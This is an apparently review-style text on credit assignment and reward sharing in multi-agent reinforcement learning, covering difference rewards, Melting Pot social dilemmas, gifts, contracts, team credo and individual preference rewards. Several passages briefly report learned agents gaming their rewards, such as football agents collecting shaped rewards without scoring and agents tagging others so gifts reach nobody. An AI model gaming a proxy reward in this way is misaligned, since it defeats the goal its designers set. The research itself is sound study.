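Agents can benefit from optimism, which means giving more weight to the best payoff an action could bring than to its average so far, on the assumption that the partner will learn to match it. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic method earned 275 in a 25-round climbing game, or 11 a round, while the three other methods earned totals between 150 and 175. But optimism is risky when bad results come from the environment rather than from a partner's exploration. It can also fail when there are several best outcomes. Claus and Boutilier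 found that purely optimistic agents did poorly in a game with two best outcomes because they could not agree on one, while agents that also considered their partner's past choices reached a best outcome every time.

Agents can also coordinate by seeing each other's plans. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports one run in which two agents whose policies were short, readable programs both committed to their first actions and received a reward of 11.

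### The difference reward

When the problem is noise from other agents, the designer can subtract it. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied rewards of this form:

difference reward = group's total − group's total if this agent had been absent or taken a default action

The second term doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so changing that action changes the agent's difference reward by exactly as much as it changes the group's total. The agent therefore has the same incentive as under a team reward. The other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, at least when contributions simply add up.

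In the game with a hundred agents, defecting is the default action, and each cooperator adds 2 to the group's total. Suppose one agent defects in a trial where 70 others cooperate, and cooperates in a trial where 65 others do.

| Agent's choice | Others cooperating | Group's total | Total if the agent had defected | Difference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects | 70 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
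| Cooperates | 65 | 132 | 130 | 2 |

The group's total makes cooperating look like a loss of 8. The difference reward correctly shows a gain of 2, and the agent's own reward would have shown a loss of 1.

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards in a game where agents choose which nights to visit a bar, and a night is worth little if too few or too many come. With a team reward, small groups did adequately, but performance fell as the group grew. It fell much less with difference rewards. When each agent chose one night, difference rewards worked best with an imaginary average attendance as the default. Staying at home also worked well as the default, but attending every night worked poorly. Wolpert and Tumer liken the team reward to stock options, which they say usually motivate staff better in small companies, where each employee can see some effect on the share price.

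The difference reward doesn't solve the climbing game. If a2 is the default, the first agent's average rewards against a random partner become −10 for a0, −11.3 for a1 and 0 for a2. All three have fallen by the same amount, so a2 still looks best.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that a version of the difference reward leaves the average update to each policy unchanged and only reduces its variance. This is true for a single decision, but it can fail in tasks with several steps if the designer makes a separate comparison at each step. Suppose an agent opens a gate and its teammates earn 10 on the next step by going through it. On the first step, opening the gate has not yet earned anything, so the difference is zero. On the second, the gate is already open in both the real and the alternative version, so the difference is zero again.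 The agent gets no credit for the 10 unless the comparison runs from the first step to the end.

### What the difference reward requires

The designer has to work out what the group's reward would have been if the agent had acted differently. If there is a formula for that reward, the designer can calculate this. Otherwise, the designer needs a simulator that can return to the same moment and run again with one action changed. According to *Look Back* (2026), this takes K extra evaluations for K agents.

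Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, used such a simulator to train eight firefighting agents with the same learning algorithm but different rewards. The score is the average burning time across the map, so lower is better.

| Reward for each agent | Burn score |
| --- | --- |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating ground at or near the fire | 24.7% |
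| Difference reward, from replaying one step | 20.9% |

The difference reward beat both alternatives in all eight sets of matched runs. The local reward was easy to connect to an agent's own actions, but it rewarded agents for duplicating each other's work and for treating ground where treatment saved nothing. The replay used to calculate the difference reward has to repeat the same random events as the original. In a test under earlier rules, Moghaddasi found that using fresh random events for each version made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger.

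Where replay isn't possible, a neural network can estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a network called a critic to predict the team's future reward for each action an agent might take. They then credited the agent with the difference between the predicted reward for its chosen action and the average across its possible actions. This worked better than the other methods of its type that they tested in the video game StarCraft. In the wildfire task, a similar critic scored 27.0%, no better than the shared reward. Half of those runs had stopped learning, but removing the cause didn't improve the result. The critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's reward well but overstated the credit for individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. They had learned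 only from the actions that agents took, so they had little data on the alternatives. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to teams of language models by removing one model and running the rest again.

Some tasks need several agents at once. If a task needs two agents and only one turns up, removing that agent doesn't change the team's reward, so it gets no credit for coming. Moghaddasi cites a 2016 method called D++ that addresses this by adding imaginary copies of the agent and measuring how the team's reward changes.

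The difference reward also needs a single designer who can set every agent's reward. Suppose four agents complete a job worth 8 that would fail if any one of them were missing. Each agent's difference reward is then 8, for a total of 32, so if the rewards are payments, the other 24 must come from outside the job. When agents belong to different owners, each owner can keep training its agent for the owner's own result, since the difference reward measures what an agent contributes to the group but gives its owner no reason to want that contribution.

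## Simulated commons: how much reward must be shared

In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level s* of three simulated worlds from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how learning agents behave together. They started with agents that had learned to act for themselves, then reduced each agent's share of its own reward in steps to find where the group began to cooperate.

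### The rules of the three games

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from four large and two small patches, and each apple earns its picker a reward of 1. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain in the patch, and they never grow back once the patch is empty. Suppose that picking an apple now leaves the group with three fewer later. If all the agents pick at the same speed, they share that loss equally. With two agents, the picker gains 1 apple now and loses 1.5 later, so it should wait. With seven, it loses only about 0.4 later, so it gains by picking even though the group loses.

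In Clean Up, seven agents also earn 1 for each apple, but the apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up over time, slowing the growth and stopping it completely at 40%. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing directly for it and can't pick apples while cleaning, so they are tempted to leave the work to others. One agent achieves little alone, because at least two must clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies of the language model GPT-6 Luna played a similar game. One copy wrote afterwards that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, while another had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten none.

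In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms whose colour determines who gets the reward.

| Mushroom | Reward to the agent that eats it | Reward to each of the other four | Group's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

The temptation seems to be to eat red mushrooms, which are best for the eater and worst for the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, so agents can use them to punish selfish eating.

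### Finding the point where agents cooperate

Each agent had its own neural network and learned independently with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Willis and colleagues repeated every experiment five times from different random starting points. They began with one agent in each world, then added others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs. With five or more agents, the total harvest collapsed as they stripped the patches of apples.

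Willis and colleagues chose the resulting policies as a hard starting point. If agents give up selfish behaviour even from there, they will probably learn to cooperate from easier starting points too. The researchers lowered the own share in nine steps, ending at full sharing, and trained for another 9,000 episodes at each step. The table gives the mean collective return for the steps around s*, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets.

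| Own share | Weight on own reward relative to each other agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

In Commons Harvest, the return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, by which point all five runs had recovered. Returns in Clean Up improved more gradually.

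With only five runs, a value of s could have the highest mean by chance. Willis and colleagues therefore used the value with the highest mean as the reference in Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group, to find which other values did significantly worse. They estimated s* as the largest own share that did not do significantly worse. The estimate is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

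The Clean Up estimate depends on the significance threshold. An own share counted as worse if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 10% of the time. For an own share of 0.29, that probability was 6%, so it counted as worse. Under the more common 5% threshold, it would not have, and the estimate would have risen to between 0.29 and 0.33.

Each step also gave the agents more training, which may account for some of the improvement. A second set of runs is consistent with this. Willis and colleagues took agents that had only played alone and trained them in a full group at a fixed own share. The agents did not learn to cooperate with an own share of 1, but they did with one slightly above the estimated range for s*, though more slowly than at s*. The estimate therefore describes how much sharing agents need to abandon selfish habits, and agents without those habits may need less.

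Full sharing also led to cooperation in both games. The own shares below s* that Willis and colleagues listed had slightly lower mean returns, but no difference was significant. Cooperating agents could still fall short of the best possible policy. In Commons Harvest, seven agents under full sharing collected fewer apples than a single agent working alone, so they would all have received more reward if six had stayed in an empty corner and left the harvest to the seventh.

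A recording from Clean Up shows how sharing changed the way agents divided the work. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others picked. With an own share of 0.25, for example, a cleaner gets an eighth of the reward for each of those apples.

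### Why sharing did not help in Externality Mushrooms

In Externality Mushrooms, lowering the share of its own reward that each agent kept slightly reduced the total reward. To find out why, Willis and colleagues measured what cooperating and defecting agents earned when mixed in different proportions. In Commons Harvest, every extra cooperator raised the total, yet an agent always earned more by defecting. In Externality Mushrooms, the total was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

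Selfish agents in this game generally do better by cooperating. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and each agent earns 0.4 whenever anyone eats one. Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to more than the immediate reward from eating red mushrooms.

This was hard to learn because the benefit of eating a green mushroom arrives many steps later and depends on what other agents eat, while a red one gives a reward of 1 immediately. Agents that started training in a group of five ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started alone learned to eat green ones, because a lone agent receives the whole reward of 2, and they kept eating them as others joined.

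Sharing might still have helped the agents that never learned to eat green mushrooms. Under full sharing, a red mushroom gives each agent a reward of 0.2 and a green one gives 0.4, so green is better even in the short term. But Willis and colleagues tested sharing only on agents that had started alone and had already learned the value of green mushrooms.

### Who would agree to share?

In these experiments, the researchers set every agent's own share. If the agents had different owners, those owners would have to agree to it. In an earlier paper, Willis and colleagues suggest a voluntary, one-time commitment before the game begins to pass on a fixed fraction of all future rewards. They point out that an agent can profit from giving reward away if this changes how the recipients behave.

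This can happen even when only one agent shares. In the two-player game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, suppose the first player commits to passing on half of its reward. The second player now gets back 1.5 when it cooperates, for a net gain of 0.5. The first player still does better by defecting, so it ends up with 1.5 and the second player with 0.5, instead of 0 each without the commitment.

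In a large group, a lone sharer has much less influence. If it splits half of its reward among 99 others, each receives about half a percent of that reward, which is far too little to persuade an agent to take an action that lowers its own reward. Many agents have to share at once, but each may prefer to let the others do it.

### Gifts

One way to leave the decision to the agents is to let them give rewards during the game. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents this option in Harvest, an earlier game with similar rules to Commons Harvest. An agent could send a gift of 1, split equally among the agents in front of it. It could also tag other agents with a beam, which removed them from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for paying for gifts:

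- The giver loses as much reward as it gives.
- Each agent has a budget of 40 per episode that it can only give away.
- Each agent earns 1 unit of gift budget for every two apples it collects.

With either kind of budget, the agents over-harvested for about 2,000 training episodes before recovering, just as they did without gifts. When each gift reduced the giver's own reward, the agents avoided this over-harvesting and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

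But generosity explains little of this result. The training method sometimes made agents act at random, which included giving gifts that reduced their own reward. According to Lupu and Precup, the agents learned to tag anyone in front of them so that these accidental gifts would reach nobody. This made them good at tagging early on, and tagging protects the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting at any time. By the end of training, the agents had almost stopped giving. When Lupu and Precup disabled both tagging and gifts, the agents eventually over-harvested under every rule. The decline was slower for those whose gifts had reduced their own reward, which Lupu and Precup take as a sign that gifts had encouraged some restraint.

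Gifts of a fixed size can also stop working if the rewards in the game grow. If every reward becomes ten times larger, so does the gain from defecting, and a gift of 1 may no longer offset it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found that two earlier incentive methods failed to maintain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when rewards drifted in this way. In the paper's own method, DRIVE, agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the amounts exchanged grow with the rewards. Once the agents' average rewards have settled, the exchange swaps the rewards of a defector and the cooperator it exploited. In the two-player game above, the defector would get −1 and the cooperator 3.

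The longer version of *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports that DRIVE also worked well with twelve agents in Harvest. However, the exchange is built into the agents, so these results don't show whether a selfish agent would choose to take part. Sharing a fixed fraction of rewards avoids the scale problem more simply, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves s* unchanged.

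### Trading shares

Agents could instead trade stakes in each other's future rewards. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Schmid, Kölle and Matheis, 2022) tested several versions of this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the agents had to split all rewards equally, both learned to cooperate. When each agent could choose at every step whether to share, and sharing happened only if both chose it, they learned to defect.

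Letting the agents trade stakes in each other's rewards worked better. Each agent began with all of its own reward, and trades happened only when both agents wanted them. Training was slow and the agents first drifted towards defection, but they learned to cooperate. When they could trade in steps of 10%, each settled at roughly 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's.

Both versions required consent from both agents, so consent alone doesn't explain the difference. When the agents chose at every step whether to share, an agent could stop sharing at the moment it defected. With trading, a stake stayed in place until both agents agreed to reverse the exchange, so a defector still bore part of the harm it caused.

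Schmid and colleagues also tested small versions of Clean Up. In one version, each agent chose the fraction of its own reward it wanted to keep, and the highest fraction applied to everyone. Any agent could therefore prevent sharing, but none could keep its own reward while the others shared theirs. Whether there were two agents or three, some learned to clean and others to harvest. With three, the fraction did not settle, so the agents had not clearly learned how much to share.

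In another version, each of three agents could either join a pool, which its members divided equally, or stay out. None of them learned to clean the river. An agent outside the pool could keep every apple it picked and still benefit from any cleaning the members did. Any voluntary sharing scheme has this problem when the members' work benefits everyone.

### Learning how much to share

In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents learn how to mix their rewards during training. Each agent decides how to divide its own reward among itself and the others, and starts by keeping 99%. It occasionally tries a slightly different division for a random number of training steps. If its results get worse during the trial, it moves away from that division. Otherwise, it leaves its settings unchanged.

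In one test, four drivers each needed 65 minutes to cross a road network. Adding a shortcut raised this to 80 minutes, because every driver had a reason to take it whatever the others did. Selfish learners all ended up on the shortcut, while agents using D3C came close to the lowest possible total travel time.

In five-player Clean Up, D3C raised both the group's total reward and the agents' individual rewards compared with selfish learning. The agents took turns cleaning, and all earned something from apples. With full sharing, three agents always harvested while two only cleaned. If the shared reward is just a training signal, and each owner keeps the apples its own agent picks, the owners of the two cleaners get nothing and would have good reason to prefer D3C. But D3C was less effective in HarvestPatch, another game about over-harvesting, where the total reward improved only slowly.

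Gemp and colleagues also proved that, in a modified prisoner's dilemma, agents using D3C do better than selfish ones even when some agents refuse to take part. The proof depends on two unusual features of the game. Players can cooperate with some opponents and defect against others, and a player is worse off when two of its opponents cooperate with each other. In Clean Up, the cleaners can't keep the benefits of a clean river from an agent that refuses to share.

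### Contracts

A contract can make transfers of reward between agents depend on what they do. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes such a contract, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the rewards they receive.

In the two-player game, a contract might make any defector pay 2 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel.

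| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other player does. Each player can expect 2 with the contract and 0 without it, so both have a reason to sign. A gift offers no such assurance, because the giver can withhold it after the other player has cooperated.

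Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts of this kind can solve any social dilemma in which the agents see the full state of the game. If one agent proposes the contract and can choose from a rich enough set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. The proposer can demand a payment that leaves the others no better off than if they had refused to sign. In the example, it could ask for 2, keep the whole gain of 4, and leave the other player with 0. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't necessarily help, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make the result fairer, though this may reduce the total.

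The experiments tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In Clean Up, a contract set a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, and the other agents split the cost. The immediate payment also made it easier for agents to learn that cleaning was worthwhile, because they didn't have to wait for others to pick apples. In Harvest, an agent had to pay the others if it took an apple with fewer than four neighbouring apples.

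At first, agents learned to negotiate and play at the same time. This worked in simple games but did poorly in Clean Up with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues then had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. With this method, contracts produced higher total reward than gifts or selfish training in Clean Up, and in Harvest with four or eight agents. Selfish training did best in Harvest with two agents, where there was enough room for both.

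Contracts can also help when cooperation would otherwise benefit only one side. In a traffic game, slow cars blocked an ambulance that lost 100 reward for every step of delay, while each car lost only 1. The cars had no reason to give way until the ambulance could offer them some of its own reward in exchange. Contracts greatly increased the total reward.

For these contracts, the researchers had to decide in advance which actions the agents could pay for, a step that sharing a fixed fraction of rewards does not require. The software also applied every transfer automatically, so no agent could break a contract. In a contract between real owners, someone would have to check who had cleaned the river and enforce the payment.

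In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write contracts themselves. They told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Each model proposed a contract, voted on the proposals, and decided whether to accept the winner. The average payoff rose from 7% without contracts to 80% with them, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Repeating the game with the same partners raised the average to only 59%.

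Contracts helped some models more than others. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Cooperation could still fail with contracts available. Tewolde and colleagues note that it remains an equilibrium for every agent to reject the contract and defect, since an agent gains nothing by accepting a contract that the others refuse.

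## Mixed rewards and team size in simulated populations

Full sharing gives agents a reason to cooperate in every social dilemma of the kind defined earlier, but a smaller degree of sharing can be easier to learn from. Willis and colleagues trained agents that had previously only played alone, and in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest, results were better when each agent kept a share s* of its own reward than under full sharing. They suggest that agents which keep more of their own reward can learn more easily what their own actions achieve.

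*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) had already reported such a gap and described what the agents did differently.

### A little self-interest in Clean Up

Radke and colleagues divided each population into teams and gave every agent a reward with three parts:

new reward = own weight × own reward + team weight × team average + population weight × population average

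The researchers call these weights, which add up to 1, the agent's credo. In Clean Up, six agents formed three teams of two. The researchers tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, training the agents eight times on each combination from different random starting points. The table gives the mean reward per agent for four combinations. It also shows how much an apple adds to an agent's new reward, depending on who picks it.

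| Weights (own, team, population) | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 1 (full sharing) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents with purely individual rewards did worst, but agents that weighted their own reward at 0.2 and the population's at 0.8 earned a third more than agents under full sharing.

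The difference came from how the agents divided the work. Under full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked over 700 apples each. With a little self-interest, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Two cleaners were enough to keep the apples growing, so the other two added little under full sharing. The fully sharing group collected less because too many agents had settled into cleaning, which earned no direct reward, and not because any were lazy or free-riding.

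Under full sharing, an apple adds the same 0.17 to an agent's reward whoever picks it. A cleaner that tries picking apples benefits only if the group's total rises, and it has to notice that rise among all the apples the others are picking. With weights of 0.2 on individual reward and 0.8 on shared reward, an apple it picks adds 2.5 times as much to its reward as one picked by another agent, so it can learn more easily that picking increases its reward. The remaining cleaners still have a reason to clean, because each gets 0.13 for every apple the four pickers collect.

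Radke and colleagues show the behaviour from a single trial for each set of weights, which they chose as representative. They could not average the trials because an agent that cleans in one may pick apples in another. The plotted trial may also have gone better than most, because four agents picking 600 apples each would bring the average for six agents to 400, well above the reported 305.5.

The best mixture leaves an own share of 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33. This is slightly above the self-interest level of 0.25 to 0.29 that Willis and colleagues measured in Clean Up with seven agents. The results are closer when compared by the ratio of the weight an agent gives its own reward to the weight it gives each other agent's, which is 2.5 here and about 2 to 2.5 in Willis and colleagues' measurements. The match could still be a coincidence. The two groups used different versions of the game,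 and the next mixture that Radke and colleagues tried between individual reward and full sharing had an own share of 0.5, so the true best value could lie anywhere in a wide range.

Sharing within small teams worked nearly as well. Four of the five best combinations gave the team's reward a weight of at least 0.6. When agents gave their own reward a weight of 0.2 and their team's 0.8, two teams each split into one cleaner and one picker, while both members of the third team picked apples. The third team free-rode on the other two, but this happened to produce the best division of labour. With a team weight of 0.6, only one team fully divided the work. One member of another team cleaned some of the time but also went after apples, and the river stayed too dirty to grow enough apples for everyone.

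### Cooperation with outsiders

Radke and colleagues also placed 25 agents in five teams and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners. Cooperating cost an agent 1 and gave its partner 5. Each agent could see its partner's team but not its partner's identity. Agents with purely individual reward quickly learned to defect against everyone, and agents under full sharing learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents that received only their team's average cooperated with their teammates, and almost all also cooperated with outsiders.

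This is surprising because helping an outsider costs the team 1 and brings it nothing. Agents with team reward learned to cooperate in five of nine versions of the game, which had different costs and different chances of meeting a teammate. The researchers calculated that, for a single round in which an agent does not know its partner's team, cooperation was worthwhile in only one of the nine versions.

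That calculation slightly understates how attractive cooperation was. It splits two teammates' rewards only between those two and assigns an agent the full loss from helping an outsider, although all five members of a team shared everything. With five-way sharing, helping a teammate raises an agent's reward by 0.8, and helping an outsider lowers it by 0.2. An agent that met teammates a fifth of the time and could not tell them from outsiders would therefore be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Across the nine versions, such an agent would gain from cooperating in two and be indifferent in one, which still doesn't account for all five.

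Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that cooperation with teammates gave the agents strong positive feedback. The sizes of these effects fit that account, since a loss of 0.2 is hard to notice when one teammate's luck in another match can change the shared reward by 1. This noise may have hidden the benefit of defecting, just as similar noise hid the benefit of picking apples in Clean Up. An agent that learned more accurately would do better by defecting against outsiders, so this cooperation might not last.

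An earlier experiment also suggests that the size of the benefit matters. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, ran the same kind of game with 30 agents. When cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2, agents in five teams of six cooperated with teammates but defected against outsiders. When cooperating gave the partner 5, they cooperated with outsiders too. With benefits of 5 or 10, agents in equal teams of any size from two up earned about as much as they did under full sharing.

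### How large should a team be?

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved one theorem about how teammates help an agent learn and another about how they hinder it.

The helpful effect concerns indirect work such as cleaning, which earns nothing itself but allows someone else to earn. Their example has two places, a switch and a reward. Visiting the switch makes the reward available, and someone has to visit it again after each collection. An agent on its own always gets 0 at the switch. If it has teammates, it gets part of the reward whenever one of them is collecting at that moment. Let z be the probability that a given teammate is not at the reward. In a team of n, the chance that at least one teammate is there is

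1 − z^(n − 1)

With z = 0.5, this is 50% in a team of two and 94% in a team of five. An agent in a larger team is therefore more likely to receive a reward while doing indirect work, which encourages it to repeat that work.

But an agent would receive the same shared reward while standing idle. To learn that visiting the switch matters, it has to detect that its teammates earn more afterwards, which gets harder as the team grows. The other theorem assumes that the agents start with random policies and have identical reward functions. As the number of teammates increases, their average reward approaches a constant, and Radke and colleagues conclude that the information it provides about the agents' actions falls to zero.

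The proof is loose in measuring information by how much the average reward varies. Rewarding each agent with the total instead of the average would restore the variation without giving any agent more information about its own actions. The conclusion about individual agents still holds because of the noise from teammates' rewards described earlier.

Radke and colleagues tested team size in four environments. Besides the switch and the reward, the first environment had two useless places. A lone agent achieved 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 66.5%. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns. Agents in larger teams spent too much time at the switch and too little at the reward. They also learned nearly the same value for every action, a sign that they could not tell which actions mattered.

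In Clean Up, teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking apples. The two cleaners in the team of four took separate halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch.

The third environment was Neural MMO, a large world in which agents had to gather both food and water. They shared what they found and earned a reward only when they raised whichever stock was lower. A lone agent stayed near the centre of the map and learned nothing useful. In teams of two to four, some agents gathered food and others water. In teams of five and nine, the agents began to get in each other's way.

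In these two experiments, the team was the whole population, so larger teams also meant more crowding on the same map. The average reward could have fallen simply because there were more agents to feed. However, Radke and colleagues report that agents in larger teams acted more randomly, which crowding alone would not obviously cause. The 2022 experiments in Clean Up offer a cleaner comparison because the population stayed at six. Agents split into two teams of three or three teams of two earned more than agents in one team of six.

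The fourth environment was another prisoner's dilemma. One teammate was enough to produce high cooperation across the population, although agents met that teammate in only 3% of rounds. In teams of thirty, agents chose almost at random. But in the credo experiments, 25 agents under full sharing had learned to cooperate with everyone, so there is evidently no fixed team size at which a shared reward stops working. In the later experiment, agents nearly always met members of another team, so the shared reward gave them little information and little reason to cooperate.

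### Does the advantage of partial sharing hold up?

Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, repeated the comparison in Clean Up with a newer version of the training software and twice as much training. Team reward again did better than full sharing over four trials. Full sharing produced three cleaners and three pickers instead of four and two. Two of the eight trials in the 2022 study had also ended with three of each, so the division of labour varies, even though full sharing consistently leads too many agents to clean.

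Radke and Tilbury also let agents adjust their own weights. After every 96 episodes, a second learner in each agent could change the weights in steps of 0.2, based on the agent's reward. These agents all started with full sharing and averaged 320 by the end of training, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed fixed at full sharing. In the trial that Radke and Tilbury describe, one of the three cleaners became a picker halfway through, after putting more weight on its own and its team's rewards for a period. The agents did not settle on a common mixture.

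An independent test supports the result in Clean Up but not in every game. *SocialJax* (2025) compared five degrees of sharing, from individual reward to a common reward for everyone, in a collection of social dilemmas. Agents in Clean Up did best at the midpoint, ahead of the common reward. But agents in Gift Refinement needed the common reward, and any reduction in sharing hurt their performance more than in any other game. The paper attributes this to an especially strong temptation to free-ride. Keeping some individual reward makes learning easier but also restores some of the incentive to defect, and the balance between these effects depends on the game.

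Individual reward can be enough when there is little conflict between the agent and the group. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones completed more of their tasks with individual reward than with shared reward. The gap was smaller where rewards were easy to obtain. As the number of drones grew, each one had less information about whether it had contributed to the shared result.

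Large teams can also learn from a single shared reward with other training methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, trained teams of language models on one collective reward without estimating each agent's contribution, and the models learned to take on different roles.

In four-agent Clean Up, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found that individual reward failed and collective reward was essential. But under the collective reward, one agent took over most of the apple picking while another mainly cleaned. An existing method that tries to balance individual and collective goals also struggled. The paper's own method adjusts each update when the individual and collective rewards push a policy in different directions. It gave better results for the worst-off agent and on the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any agent earns almost nothing.

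A group's total reward can be high even when one agent earns almost nothing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compared nine ways of training agents in Clean Up. Total reward differed by at most a sixth between the paper's own method and the versions it was designed to improve on, but four of the nine methods left the poorest agent with almost nothing. That agent stopped improving within the first two million frames of training and never recovered.

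The credo studies reported high equality, but they measured it after the agents had shared their rewards. Under full sharing, all six agents have the same reward by definition, even if only two of them picked any apples.

### Individual rewards as guidance

Designers can also give agents individual rewards for how they carry out a shared task. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to musicians who each have their own taste but have to please the same audience. They gave each agent a preferred policy and rewarded it for acting in line with that policy. With a weight w on the shared task, its reward was

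new reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × preference reward

Suppose the agents have found the best way to do the task, but one of them would gain g in preference reward by switching to another action. If the switch would cost L in task reward, the agent has no reason to make it as long as

w > g/(g + L)

For example, if an agent would gain 1 from following its own preference and lose 3 on the task, it will still choose the best action for the task at any task weight above 1/4. Preferences can therefore have substantial weight without changing the best result, but this calculation gives no reason to expect them to improve it.

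In experiments by Durugkar and colleagues, mixing agents' individual preferences with the shared task reward improved performance on the shared task. In one task, four predators had to surround a single prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Their preferred policies included three known ways of catching the prey and one that moved at random. A search over 34 training runs found that the best weights on the shared task reward were low, between 0.09 and 0.35. With these weights, the predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half the time of the strongest baseline. In another task, four agents each played one note and together had to form a varied sequence of valid chords. The best mixture scored more than three times as high as the task reward alone.

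Picking the best of 34 runs will favour a lucky one, but in a broader comparison that averaged eight or nine runs for each mixture, giving some weight to the agents' preferences also often helped. Useful knowledge about catching prey, which most of the predators' preferences contained, may explain only part of this benefit, because an intermediate mixture beat the task reward alone even when the agents preferred random moves, though they did worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the gap between their theory and these results.

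Individual rewards help most when the team's reward is rare. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which the team earns a reward only after agents have coordinated. In a chase, for instance, each predator earned 5 for hitting a prey, but the team earned 20 only when at least two predators hit the same one. Agents that learned only from the team reward made almost no progress, while agents with individual reward did well. Adding the two rewards together worked less well than individual reward alone.

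Badly chosen individual rewards can prevent a team from achieving its goal. In one task, three agents had to reach a landmark together, but it was so small that they were bound to collide there. Their individual rewards encouraged them to approach the landmark and to avoid collisions. These rewards helped at first but later stopped the agents from completing the task.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated football. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and the individual rewards covered positioning, passing, shooting and keeping the ball. Agents with only individual rewards scored more goals early in training, but their scoring fell after about 15 million steps as they found ways to collect those rewards without scoring. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards also started fast but ended below those with only the team reward. Agents with only the team reward learned slowly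 and reached the highest level near the end of training, which lasted 50 million steps.

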